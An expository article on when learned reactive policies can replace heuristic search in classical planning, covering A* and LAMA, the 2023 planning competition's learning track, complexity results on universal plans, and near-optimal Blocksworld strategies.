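# When Learned Reactive Policies Can Replace Heuristic Search in Classical Planning, and What Is Lost

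## Searching for a plan and following a policy

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to one that meets a goal. "Classical" refers to simplifying assumptions: every action has exactly one outcome, and the planner has complete information about the situation and a correct model of what each action does. Loading trucks, running an elevator and solving a sliding puzzle can all be described as classical planning problems.

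Heuristic search has been the dominant approach to classical planning since about 2000. The planner explores possible sequences of actions, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and starts from scratch on each new problem. The alternative is to learn one policy for a whole family of problems, usually from small examples, and then apply it step by step without exploration. This is attractive if the same kind of problem comes up thousands of times. But a learned policy usually lacks the guarantees that search provides, and its plans may be longer than necessary.

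### Domains, instances and plans

*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines a planning problem as a domain paired with an instance. The domain specifies the predicates (the properties and relations that objects can have) and the action schemas, which are templates with preconditions and effects. The instance specifies the objects, the initial state and the goal.

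In Gripper, an old test domain, a robot with two grippers has to carry balls from room A to room B. The predicates record which room the robot is in, which room each ball is in, which ball a gripper holds and whether a gripper is free. The three action schemas are move, pick and drop. The robot can pick up a ball only if they are in the same room and a gripper is free. Afterwards, that gripper holds the ball and is no longer free. Every instance of Gripper shares these schemas, but the number of balls varies.

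A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action is applicable in a state that contains its preconditions, and applying it leads to exactly one next state. A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. With four balls, the robot can pick up two, move, drop both, go back, and do the same with the other two. This takes eleven actions, and no plan is shorter. Optimal planning requires a plan of least cost, which here means the fewest actions, while satisficing planning allows any plan.

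The number of states grows much faster than the plans do. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, count the reachable states of Gripper with n balls (two or more) as

Sₙ = 2 · (2ⁿ + 2n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1) · 2ⁿ⁻²)

The leading 2 is the number of rooms the robot can be in, and the three terms in the bracket are the numbers of ball arrangements with zero, one and two balls in the grippers. There are 256 states with four balls and 10,092,544 with sixteen, although the shortest plan for sixteen balls has only 47 actions.

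### Best-first search and its guarantees

Best-first search keeps a frontier of states that it has generated but not yet examined. At each step it takes the frontier state with the best score and checks whether it is a goal. If it isn't, the search expands it by generating every state that one action can reach from it. The score is based on g, the cost of the path found so far from the initial state, or h, a heuristic function that estimates the cost still to go, or both.

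In Gripper with two balls, the shortest plan is pick, pick, move, drop, drop. Let the heuristic h be the sum of two for each ball on the floor of room A, because the robot must still pick it up and drop it, and one for each ball in a gripper. The initial state has h = 4 and five successors. The robot can pick up either ball with either gripper (h = 3), or move to room B carrying nothing (h = 4).

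Greedy best-first search ranks states only by h. It expands the initial state, one of the states with h = 3, a state with both balls in hand (h = 2), the state with both balls in hand in room B, and a state with one ball dropped. The next state it takes from the frontier is the goal, so it makes five expansions. A* ranks states by h plus the cost of reaching them. A state with one ball in hand scores 1 + 3 = 4, and a state with both in hand scores 2 + 2 = 4. The heuristic does not rule out a plan of cost 4 through any state with this score, so A* expands all seven of them before any with score 5. It makes nine expansions in total. Weighted A* (WA*) multiplies h by a weight w above 1, which makes it behave more like greedy search.

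| Algorithm | Score, lowest first | Expansions with two balls | Cost of the plan it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | g + h | 9 | The least possible, if h is admissible |
| WA* with w = 2 | g + w·h | 5 | At most w times the least, if h is admissible |
| Greedy best-first | h | 5 | No bound |

(The counts assume that each algorithm breaks ties in favour of the lower h.)

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost to a goal. The heuristic above is admissible because it ignores moves and counts only the pick-ups and drops that must still happen. With an admissible heuristic, A* returns a lowest-cost plan. When it selects a goal state of cost C, every other state in the frontier has g + h of at least C, and because h never overestimates, no path through those states can reach a goal at a cost below C.

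Two further guarantees do not require an admissible heuristic. If the state space is finite, and the search records the states it has visited and never discards one from which the goal is still reachable, it will find a plan whenever one exists. If there is no plan, the frontier will eventually be empty, which proves that the problem is unsolvable. Both guarantees depend on having enough time and memory, so a planner that reaches its time limit without finding a plan has not shown whether one exists.

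Gripper shows how much search it can take to guarantee an optimal plan. Helmert and Röger showed that A* must expand at least 125 of the 256 states with four balls, and 5,046,269 states with sixteen, even when its heuristic is too low by only one action. The robot can take the balls in any order and any pairing, so about half of all states lie on some shortest plan and A* cannot rule them out. Two leading optimal planners of the time each solved at most eight of the twenty standard Gripper instances, while satisficing planners solved all twenty in a few milliseconds. The lower bound does not cover planners that exploit the symmetry between balls. Gripper is therefore a good reason to avoid proving optimality with plain A*, but not a reason to avoid satisficing search.

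### What it means for a policy to solve a domain

A reactive policy is a function from the current state and goal to the next action. Geffner and Bonet (2026), in *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, a conference tutorial, write a strategy for Gripper as a small program with loops. Much the same strategy, as rules that look only at the current state, reads:

1. If the robot is in room A with a free gripper, and a ball lies in room A, pick up a ball.
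2. If the robot is in room A holding a ball, and rule 1 does not apply, move to room B.
3. If the robot is in room B holding a ball, drop it.
4. If the robot is in room B holding nothing, and a ball lies in room A, move to room A.

The rules don't specify which ball to pick or which gripper to use, because any choice works. The formal definition allows for this by treating a policy as a set of permitted steps between states. A policy solves an instance if every run that continues for as long as the policy permits a step is finite and ends in a goal state.

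Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, identify three properties that are together necessary and sufficient for every run of a policy to end at a goal. A policy is *safe* if it never reaches a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. It is *closed* if it has a next step in every state it reaches that is neither a goal nor a dead end. It is *acyclic* if no run goes on for ever, which in a finite state space means that no run repeats a state. The result follows because a run that fails to end at a goal either goes on for ever, stops in a dead end, or stops in a state where the policy has no next step.

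The Gripper rules pass all three tests. They are safe because the robot can undo any action in this domain, so there are no dead ends. They are closed because the only states that no rule covers are those with every ball on the floor of room B. Acyclicity follows from the heuristic used in the two-ball search, which is twice the number of balls on the floor of room A plus the number in the grippers. Every pick and every drop lowers it by one, no rule raises it, and the robot never moves twice in a row, so every run stops. With an even number of balls n, all starting in room A along with the robot, a run has 2n picks and drops and n − 1 moves. For sixteen balls that is 47 steps, which is optimal, and the robot stores no alternative states.

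It is just as easy to make the policy fail by changing its rules. Without rule 4 the policy is no longer closed, and with four balls the robot stops in room B with the job half done. If the robot may also drop balls in room A, it can pick up and drop the same ball forever. Safety matters in a domain such as Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor towards loose nuts and collects spanners on the way, each of which can tighten only one nut. An agent that walks past a spanner it needs can no longer reach the goal, whatever it does next.

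A general policy has to solve every solvable instance of a domain, whatever the number of objects. Bonet and Geffner's theorem applies directly if the three properties hold in each instance. But a domain usually has infinitely many instances, so nobody can check them one by one. For the Gripper rules, the argument above covers every n at once. A learned policy often comes with no such argument, only evidence that it works on a few small training instances. *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this differs greatly from ordinary machine learning, where the test data are supposed to resemble the training data. Here the test instances may be many times larger than the training instances.

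By itself, the definition of a solution also includes an optimal planner that is rerun in every state and used only for its first action. A policy is an alternative to search because it acts without looking ahead and with little computation per step, but some domains have no small, fast policy that solves them.

Another loss is that a reactive policy does not, by itself, determine when an instance has no solution. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring generalised plans to do this. On an unsolvable instance, a reactive policy either keeps acting without reaching the goal or halts, and an observer cannot tell whether the instance is impossible or the policy is bad.

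### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training, s the average cost of solving one instance by search, and c the average cost of solving it by following the policy. Training pays off after n instances when

n · (s − c) > T

As a hypothetical example, if training takes 10 hours (36,000 seconds), search takes 20 seconds per instance and the policy takes 2, the policy saves 18 seconds per instance and makes up its training time after 2,000 instances. For someone with only a few hundred instances, search would take less time overall.

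This assumes that the policy always succeeds. If it solves only a share q of the instances and search must solve the rest, the saving per instance shrinks to q·s − c. In the invented example, a policy that works half the time saves 8 seconds per instance and needs 4,500 instances to break even, while one that works a tenth of the time never breaks even. The formula also assumes that failures are easy to notice, for instance because the policy exceeds a step limit.

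The computation needed to run a policy, c, and to search, s, both depend heavily on the domain. *AI Planning* (2024), a survey, uses the term "cost of instantiation" for the computation a generalised plan needs on a new task, which corresponds to c. It is rarely negligible, because a policy must make a decision at every step and large instances can need thousands of steps. In some domains, such as Gripper, a satisficing planner solves an instance in milliseconds, so s is tiny and a policy can save hardly any computation. The computational case for a policy is therefore strongest where satisficing search is slow or fails. These are mostly large instances, which are also the least similar to the policy's training instances.

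### LAMA and the 2023 learning track

These comparisons usually use LAMA to represent search. LAMA is a satisficing planner that works on any domain without training. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes how it combines two heuristics. One solves a simplified version of the problem, in which facts stay true once they become true, and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate. The other counts landmarks, which are conditions that must hold at some point in every plan. In Gripper, for example, each ball that starts on the floor of room A must at some point be in the left or right gripper. LAMA keeps a separate queue for each heuristic and alternates between the queues, giving extra priority to actions that either heuristic marks as promising.

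LAMA begins with greedy best-first search. Once it has a plan, it runs WA* with decreasing weights, restarting from the initial state after each improvement, until time runs out or it has exhausted the search space. The LAMA-first variant stops at the first plan. If the queues empty before the planner finds a plan, it reports that none exists.

LAMA dates from 2008 but is still competitive. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, note that it came fourth of 22 in the satisficing track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and outperformed every entrant in the track that rewards speed. In their own tests on 42 domains, the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781 instances and the best planner from 2023 solved 953. A policy that beats LAMA has therefore beaten a strong planner, but not the best search planner.

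The same competition supplied the benchmark that many later experiments use. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier learning tracks usually had training and test instances of similar difficulty, so they revealed little about scaling. For 2023 the organisers chose ten domains. Each learner received about 100 easy training instances per domain and was then tested on 90 new ones: 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard. The table shows one measure of instance size per domain, taken from the slides *IPC 2023* (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023).

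| Domain | Task | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | Blocks | 5–30 | 35–150 | 160–500 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some gluten-free | Children | 4–10 | 15–40 | 50–300 |
| Ferry | Carry cars across, one at a time | Cars | 1–20 | 10–100 | 200–1,000 |
| Floortile | Paint a grid, moving only over unpainted tiles | Grid side | 3–8 | 10–22 | 25–37 |
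| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors | Passengers | 1–10 | 20–80 | 50–500 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images and transmit the data | Waypoints | 4–10 | 15–90 | 100–200 |
| Satellite | Point, calibrate and take images | Satellites | 3–10 | 15–40 | 50–100 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places | Boxes | 1–4 | 5–35 | 40–80 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners, then tighten nuts | Spanners | 1–10 | 30–90 | 100–500 |
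| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | Packages | 1–15 | 5–45 | 20–200 |

For nine of the ten domains, the slides also describe a simple strategy for producing a plan. In Ferry, the strategy is to fetch and deliver one car at a time, which takes at most four actions per car, or up to 4,000 for the largest instances. Something close to a general policy therefore exists in these nine domains, but whether a learner finds it is an open question. The exception is Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The organisers had to build its instances to be solvable from the start.

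Learners had 24 hours per domain for training, and planners had 30 minutes per test instance. By the break-even formula, even if search used its full 30 minutes every time and the policy took no time, the policy would have to solve 48 instances to make up for a full day of training. If search took one second, the policy would have to solve 86,400. The competition did not count training time in the score.

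An instance solved at cost C earned C*/C points, where C* is the cost of a reference plan, so 900 points were available over all ten domains. Many later papers instead report coverage, the share of test instances solved within the limits. No learner in 2023 reached LAMA's total of 517.6 points. The winner, which itself relies on search, scored 508.5. Papers such as *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) and *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) still use these domains. The 2023 scores should be interpreted with care because every entrant ran on a single processor core without a graphics card, which Taitler and colleagues say heavily disfavoured the one neural entrant built for graphics cards.

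## Why no small and fast policy solves every planning problem

Nine of the ten competition domains have a simple strategy, and Gripper needs only four rules. But a theorem from 1996 shows that some planning problems have no policy that is both small and fast, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. For those problems, the difficulty is not just finding such a policy. The theorem settled much of a late-1980s debate about universal plans, a version of the idea that every planning problem has a small and fast policy.

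### The dispute over universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a way for robots to cope with surprises. His planner received only a goal, with no initial state, and returned a "universal plan" with a reaction for every situation the robot might meet. In one of his examples, a baby wanders among the blocks that a robot is trying to stack. If the baby moves a block, the robot looks up the reaction for the new situation and continues from there. In a classical problem, where nothing unexpected happens, a universal plan is a reactive policy for a fixed goal.

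Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that most such plans would be far too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, and then counted. Suppose that a robot has n independent yes/no sensors and only has to decide whether to act. There are 2ⁿ situations, and so 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. Now suppose that the robot's circuit has g logic gates with two inputs each. Every gate is one of 16 types, and every connection starts at one of the g gates or n sensors, so the number of circuits is at most

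16ᵍ · (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

The number of functions that circuits with g gates can compute reaches 2^(2ⁿ), the number of all functions of n binary sensors, only when g grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. By Ginsberg's formula, circuits with 30,000 gates can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of 20 sensors. The same is true of circuits with 15 billion gates when there are 40 sensors.

Ginsberg accepted that a universal plan could be small if the sensors supplied the right information. In the extreme case, a sensor could report which action to take. But he saw no reason to expect such sensors in realistic problems. His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", for which a universal plan must cover more than 9! = 362,880 situations.

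In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the count covers arbitrary functions, and that useful functions are not arbitrary. The counting argument would also imply that computer vision needs a circuit exponential in the number of pixels. Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem by copying a model stack from the bottom up. For each letter, it finds a matching block, moves whatever is on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in place. Its control circuit has 152 gates and acts correctly in all of the roughly 10⁵⁶ configurations of 45 blocks.

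However, the 152 gates do not include Blockhead's visual system, which can find a block with a given letter in one operation and uses markers to keep track of places between steps. Blockhead is good evidence that structure can make a controller much smaller, but because of the markers, its choice of action is not a function of the current state alone.

Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defends universal plans as a kind of cache and argues that choosing a response faster is worth using more memory. His *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) estimates how much memory can be saved by exploiting structure. Blocksworld with N blocks has about Nᴺ states, but his universal plans for it grew only as N³. With ten blocks, there are about ten billion states, while the plan size is proportional to 1,000. Schoppers attributed the difference to variables, which let one rule apply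 to many objects. The Gripper rules are small for the same reason, since they refer to "a ball" without naming one.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished between pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, and caching plans, which store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. He objected mainly to the pure kind. He did not object to preparing for likely situations and calling a planner in the rest.

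The counting argument also cannot prove that even one planning problem lacks a small policy. Almost all functions need enormous circuits, but a planning problem has a short description in terms of facts and actions. At most 2ᵐ problems have a description of m bits, and there are enough circuits with m gates to give each problem a different one.

### How a policy would solve 3SAT

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, asked what else one could compute with such a policy, and Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) extended the work in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*. Their setting has facts, actions and a goal but no initial state, much like a domain with a fixed set of objects. The policy must reach the goal from every state where a plan exists, but may take any finite number of steps. It may choose only applicable actions, and it must report success exactly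 when the goal holds. It counts as small and fast if its size, working memory and time per step are bounded by a polynomial in the length of the problem description.

The proof uses 3SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "u₁ or u₂ or not u₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

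For each number of variables n, Jonsson and colleagues construct one set of facts and actions that works for all formulas with n variables. The facts T(i) and F(i) mean that variable i is true or false, respectively, and C(j) means that clause j is true. Each of the three places in a clause can hold any variable or its negation, so there are (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses, each with its own fact.

| Action | What must hold first | What it makes true |
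|---|---|---|
| Make variable i true | Neither T(i) nor F(i) | T(i) |
| Make variable i false | Neither T(i) nor F(i) | F(i) |
| Tick off clause j, which contains variable i | T(i), and not yet C(j) | C(j) |
| Tick off clause j, which contains "not i" | F(i), and not yet C(j) | C(j) |

The goal is to have all 8n³ clauses marked. Only the initial state depends on the particular formula. Every clause that is not in the formula starts out marked, and the policy has to mark the rest.

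With three variables there are 216 possible clauses. If a formula contains only "u₁ or u₂ or not u₃" and "not u₁ or u₂ or not u₃", the other 214 clauses have a tick at the start. One plan is to make u₂ true and then tick off the two remaining clauses, which takes three actions. If the policy instead makes u₂ false and u₃ true, it reaches a dead end, because one clause now requires u₁ to be true, the other requires it to be false, and no action can undo a choice. A policy that solves every solvable state must avoid all such mistakes without searching.

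Every run is short, whether or not it succeeds. Each action makes one new fact true, and no action makes a fact false. There are 8n³ + 2n facts, so no run has more than that many steps.

If a small and fast policy existed for each n, it would give a quick test for whether a formula is satisfiable:

1. Translate the formula into an initial state.
2. Follow the policy until it reports success or gives up.
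3. Answer "yes" if it reported success, and "no" otherwise.

If the formula is satisfiable, a plan exists and the policy must reach the goal. If it isn't, no sequence of actions can mark every clause as satisfied, so the policy cannot reach the goal. The test has polynomially many steps and each takes polynomial time, so the whole test runs in polynomial time.

Small and fast policies for these planning problems would put all of NP in P/poly, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice. Advice is extra information that depends only on the size of the input, and it is allowed even if no program could compute it. This would not quite prove that P = NP, because the policy may be different for each n and there may be no practical way to find it.

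The trained weights of a neural network are well described as advice, because they stay the same for every instance the network is run on. The theorem puts no limit on the time or data used to train them, so more training cannot get around the result as long as the network has polynomial size.

The last step of the proof uses a theorem of Karp and Lipton about the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP. In an NP problem, the task is to decide whether *there is* a y that passes a quick check. One level up, the task may be to decide whether *for every* y *there is* a z such that the pair passes. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below do not.

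Karp and Lipton showed that if NP is in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Roughly, if small circuits could solve 3SAT, then one small circuit could also produce a suitable z for each y. The question "for every y, is there a z?" would become "is there a circuit that, for every y, outputs a suitable z?", which puts "there is" before "for every". This swap places quantifiers of the same kind next to each other, so they can be merged, and repeating it leaves only two.

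The theorem is conditional because nobody has proved that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. But it applies even to quite restricted problems. In the 3SAT construction, no action deletes a fact, each action has at most two preconditions, and every plan is short. Selman had already proved a similar result for policies that must produce shortest plans in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994). The later theorem allows policies to produce any plan but still requires them to solve every problem, so a small and fast policy could still solve most formulas.

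### A huge table or a slow planner

A complete policy is easy to construct if it can be very large or very slow. The large version is a table that stores the first action of a shortest plan for every state. Jonsson and colleagues arrange it as a decision tree that tests one fact at a time. With 100 facts, it takes 100 tests to find the right entry, but the tree has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, entries.

In every state, the slow version reruns the optimal planner mentioned earlier and takes the first action of the resulting plan. This program has a constant size and needs only polynomial memory, even if the plan is exponentially long. Bylander (1994) describes the method in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as the midpoint and checks the two halves separately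 and recursively. The recursion depth grows only with the logarithm of N, so the program stores few states at once, but a single decision can take exponential time.

The planner in this construction has to return *shortest* plans. Jonsson and colleagues give a small example with two facts, p and q, and the goal p. One action makes p true, one makes q true, and one makes q false. From any state without p, a single action reaches the goal, but suppose that the planner returns these plans instead:

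| Current state | Plan | Action the policy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Only q holds | Make q false, then make p true | Make q false |
| Neither holds | Make q true, then make p true | Make q true |

An agent that carried out either plan to the end would reach the goal in two steps. But a policy that replans in every state never gets to the second action. It makes q false, then true, then false again, forever. This policy is safe and closed but not acyclic, so it has only two of Bonet and Geffner's three properties. Shortest plans avoid the problem because every step reduces the remaining distance by exactly one.

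An agent can avoid the loop by remembering the plan it has started, but then it no longer chooses actions from the current state and goal alone. A learner that imitates plans from a satisficing planner such as LAMA can also get caught in a loop, because the plans for neighbouring states may lead in opposite directions.

A small and fast policy therefore exists wherever finding shortest plans takes only polynomial time. Jonsson and colleagues left open whether such a policy always exists when finding *some* plan is easy but finding a shortest plan is not.

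### A random walk instead of a plan

A policy can also be small and fast at each step if it is allowed to take a very large number of steps. Jonsson and colleagues studied this for symmetric problems, in which a single action can always undo the previous one. Their policy moves to a random neighbouring state at each step until it reaches the goal or a counter runs out. Reaching the goal proves that a plan exists. If the counter runs out, the policy reports that there is no plan. This report can be wrong, but the user can set any positive limit on the probability of missing a plan that exists.

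With k facts, the counter has to allow 2³ᵏ⁻¹/(1 − p) steps. For ten facts and p = 0.9, that is about 5.4 billion steps in a space of only 1,024 states. The bound is pessimistic, and better estimates of the number of states and transitions reduce it, but some symmetric problems have no short plans. In general, deciding whether a symmetric problem has a plan is as hard as deciding whether an unrestricted planning problem has one.

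The researchers turned the random walk into a planner called Stocplan and compared it with Graphplan, one of the fastest planners of the 1990s, on solvable instances from four domains:

- In Blocksworld, Graphplan was clearly better.
- In the Eight puzzle, where eight tiles slide around a three-by-three grid, Graphplan was faster on most instances. Its advantage shrank as plans grew longer, and on the longest one Stocplan was faster.
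- In an artificial domain with exponentially long plans, Stocplan solved larger instances.
- In a domain about switching lights on and off along a tunnel, both slowed down as the tunnel grew, but Stocplan did so more quickly.

Jonsson and colleagues called their comparison of Stocplan with Graphplan inconclusive and somewhat unfair. Graphplan always finds a plan with the fewest time steps, which may be a harder task, while Stocplan accepts any plan but works only on symmetric problems. They tentatively attributed Stocplan's results to the share of available actions that lead towards the goal. Neither plan length nor the number of states explained the results. In the artificial domain, each state has only two choices and one of them is right, so a random walk does well even though the plan is long. A Blocksworld state may have dozens of choices and only one good one.

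### What carries over to a single domain

The theorem is about planning problems in general, while a general policy only has to solve one domain. For some domains this makes no difference. The 3SAT construction fits into a single domain if variables and clauses are objects and the instance specifies which variables occur in which clauses. Four action schemas, one for each row of the table above, are enough for formulas of any size. A general policy for this domain would be a single program that works for every n without separate advice. If it took polynomial time per step, P would equal NP.

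A similar argument works for any domain. Suppose that a policy takes polynomial time per step and solves every solvable instance within B steps, where B is a polynomial in the size of the instance. To find out whether an instance is solvable, run the policy for B steps. If it has not reached the goal by then, there is no plan. So if it is NP-hard to decide whether instances of a domain have a plan, the domain has no such policy unless P = NP. (The argument also shows how a reactive policy *can* recognise unsolvable instances, if someone has proved a bound on the number of steps it needs.)

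The bound on the number of steps is essential here. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) showed that deciding whether a plan exists can be PSPACE-complete even with a fixed set of action schemas. This result does not rule out a policy that is fast per step in these domains.

Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-hard translates the transitions of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into planning actions, so that carrying out a plan amounts to running the machine. If the machine is deterministic, only one action is applicable at each point of the run, so choosing the next action is trivial. The policy of always taking that action reaches the goal whenever a plan exists, but it may need exponentially many steps, and predicting whether it will ever reach the goal is as hard as any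 problem in PSPACE.

The Towers of Hanoi is a more familiar example of cheap decisions and long plans. The task is to move a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest plan has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a policy can find the next move by looking at each disk once, from largest to smallest:

1. Begin with the goal peg as the target.
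2. If a disk is already on the target peg, keep the same target for the next disk.
3. If it is not, note the disk and its target. The smaller disks have to get out of the way, so the target for the next disk is the third peg.
4. After the smallest disk, make the last move noted.

With 20 disks, the policy checks all 20 before each move and makes 1,048,575 moves, the fewest possible. It does not need to store the plan, whereas a planner that writes out its whole solution needs exponential space as well as exponential time.

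A "fast" policy may be one that makes each decision quickly or one that completes the whole run quickly, and hardness results affect the two differently. Sokoban is the one competition domain without a simple strategy, and a general policy for it that was fast in both senses would prove that P = PSPACE.

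## Blocksworld, where any plan is easy and the shortest is hard

Finding any plan is hard in the 3SAT construction, but in Blocksworld two rules solve every instance, with plans at most twice as long as the shortest. However, no polynomial-time policy can always follow a shortest plan in Blocksworld unless P = NP.

An instance has blocks stacked in towers on a table with room for every block, and the goal is another arrangement of towers. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. A move takes a clear block and puts it on the table or on another clear block.

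### Two rules and a factor of two

A block is in its final position if everything from that block down to the table is as the goal requires. Otherwise it is misplaced, even if it sits on the right block, because something lower down is wrong. The policy is:

1. If a clear misplaced block is on top of another block, move it to the table.
2. If there is no such block, take a misplaced block whose goal position is on top of a block already in its final position, and put it there.

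We can show that this always works by giving each misplaced block a score of 2 if it stands on another block and 1 if it stands on the table. Every move lowers the total by at least one, so the policy cannot loop and makes at most two moves per misplaced block. Any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, because either that block or one beneath it has to move, and a block can only move when nothing is on it. The policy's plan is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest.

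*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proves the same bound for a slightly more sophisticated algorithm. If q of the m blocks start in their final positions, the algorithm makes at most 2(m − q) moves, and no plan has fewer than m − q.

The bound depends on the policy leaving correctly placed blocks alone. Suppose 99 blocks already form the right tower and one loose block belongs on top. The policy makes one move, whereas a cruder version that first puts every block on the table makes 197.

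Gupta and Nau showed that if the table holds only a limited number of blocks, finding a plan is still easy but requires a different algorithm. If the blocks also vary in size, and a larger block cannot rest on a smaller one, some instances have only exponentially long plans, because the Towers of Hanoi is then a special case.

### Blocks that obstruct each other

Reversing a tower of ten blocks is close to the worst case for the two rules. The policy moves the top nine blocks to the table, then stacks the other nine blocks on the first one it moved, for a total of 18 moves. The shortest plan takes ten moves. It moves the top block to the table and then puts each remaining block straight onto the new tower. All ten blocks start misplaced and must move at least once, so no plan can be shorter.

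Gupta and Nau's algorithm finds the ten-move plan. It moves a block to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise moves one to the table temporarily. They proved that moving a block to its final position never makes the shortest achievable plan longer.

McCarthy (1987), in *Heuristics for the blocks world*, had already suggested this rule and given the smallest problem it does not settle. In that problem, A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Neither can go to its final position until the other has moved, so one of them must first be put on the table. The shortest plan has three moves, although only two blocks are misplaced.

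Gupta and Nau call such an obstruction a deadlock. The agent can always escape a deadlock with an extra move, so it is not a dead end. A set of misplaced blocks b₁, …, bₚ is deadlocked if there are blocks d₁, …, dₚ such that each bᵢ is now above dᵢ but has to end up above dᵢ₊₁, with bₚ ending up above d₁. In McCarthy's example, A and C are the b's and B and D are the d's. A single misplaced block can also be deadlocked if it is above some block now and must be above the same block in the goal, because the agent has to move it aside while dealing with the lower block.

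At least one block in every deadlock has to make an extra move. The length of a shortest plan is therefore

(m − q) + r

where r is the size of the smallest set of blocks that includes at least one from each deadlock.

| Instance | Misplaced blocks | Extra moves (r) | Shortest plan | Two-rule policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the top blocks of two two-block towers | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reverse a ten-block tower | 10 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
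| Move the top block of a ten-block tower to the bottom | 10 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Gupta and Nau's 13-block example | 12 | 3 | 15 | 18 |

The 13-block example shows why choosing the extra moves greedily is risky. It has six deadlocks, because blocks a, d and g each obstruct themselves and each also forms a deadlock with a fourth block, j. Moving j to the table resolves three deadlocks, while moving any of the others resolves only two, so a greedy choice starts with j. But a, d and g have to go to the table anyway, and moving them resolves all six deadlocks. The shortest plan has 15 moves, and any plan that also puts j on the table has at least 16. If a, d and g did not obstruct themselves, j would be the right choice, and moving the other three instead would waste two moves.

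McCarthy's note includes the rule of moving self-obstructing blocks to the table immediately. This rule solves the 13-block example without search. The hard choices arise when deadlocks of two or more blocks overlap.

Gupta and Nau were surprised that deadlocks caused the difficulty. Planning researchers had used Blocksworld mainly to study a different problem, in which achieving one goal undoes another. In the standard example, Sussman's anomaly, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that completes either goal before starting on the other has to undo its work. But the instance has no deadlock, and the rule about final positions solves it in three moves (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B).

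### Why no fast policy is always optimal

Gupta and Nau proved that finding shortest plans is NP-hard when the goal specifies the position of every block. Beforehand, they had asked several prominent planning researchers how hard the problem was. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously hard.

The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether removing at most k links from a network of one-way links can break every cycle. Gupta and Nau translate each network into a Blocksworld instance where choosing k links to remove corresponds to choosing k blocks that resolve all the deadlocks. A fast method for finding shortest plans would therefore solve the network problem quickly too. They also show that deciding whether a plan of at most L moves exists is in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

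So no polynomial-time policy can always follow a shortest plan unless P = NP. Such a policy would finish within 2(m − q) moves, so one could run it and compare the number of moves with L. Training a separate polynomial-size network for each number of blocks would not avoid the problem, because if such networks always followed shortest plans, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, as in Selman's result on shortest plans.

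The two-rule policy avoids the difficulty of finding shortest plans because its plans do not have to be optimal. For one domain, this gives a positive answer to the question Jonsson and colleagues left open about problems where only shortest plans are hard to find.

### The loss on typical instances

A factor of two is the worst case. Slaney and Thiébaux (1996), in *Linear Time Near-Optimal Planning in the Blocks World*, measured how near-optimal methods do on average. The methods had very similar average ratios of plan length to the optimum, all well below two. The paper also showed how to run these methods in time proportional to the number of blocks, whereas Gupta and Nau's bound for their own algorithm was cubic. Slaney and Thiébaux's programs handled ten thousand blocks in about a second.

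Ambite and Knoblock (2001), in *Planning by Rewriting*, cite later experiments by Slaney and Thiébaux in which plans that unstack first and then stack were about 1.22 times as long as the shortest, for instances of up to about 100 blocks. The ratio of 1.8 for the ten-block reversal is therefore quite unrepresentative.

Slaney and Thiébaux conjectured that for very large random instances the simplest method might be as good on average as an optimal one. A large random instance has few towers relative to its number of blocks, so the simplest method moves almost every block twice. If the conjecture is right, deadlocks are so common that a shortest plan must also move almost every block twice.

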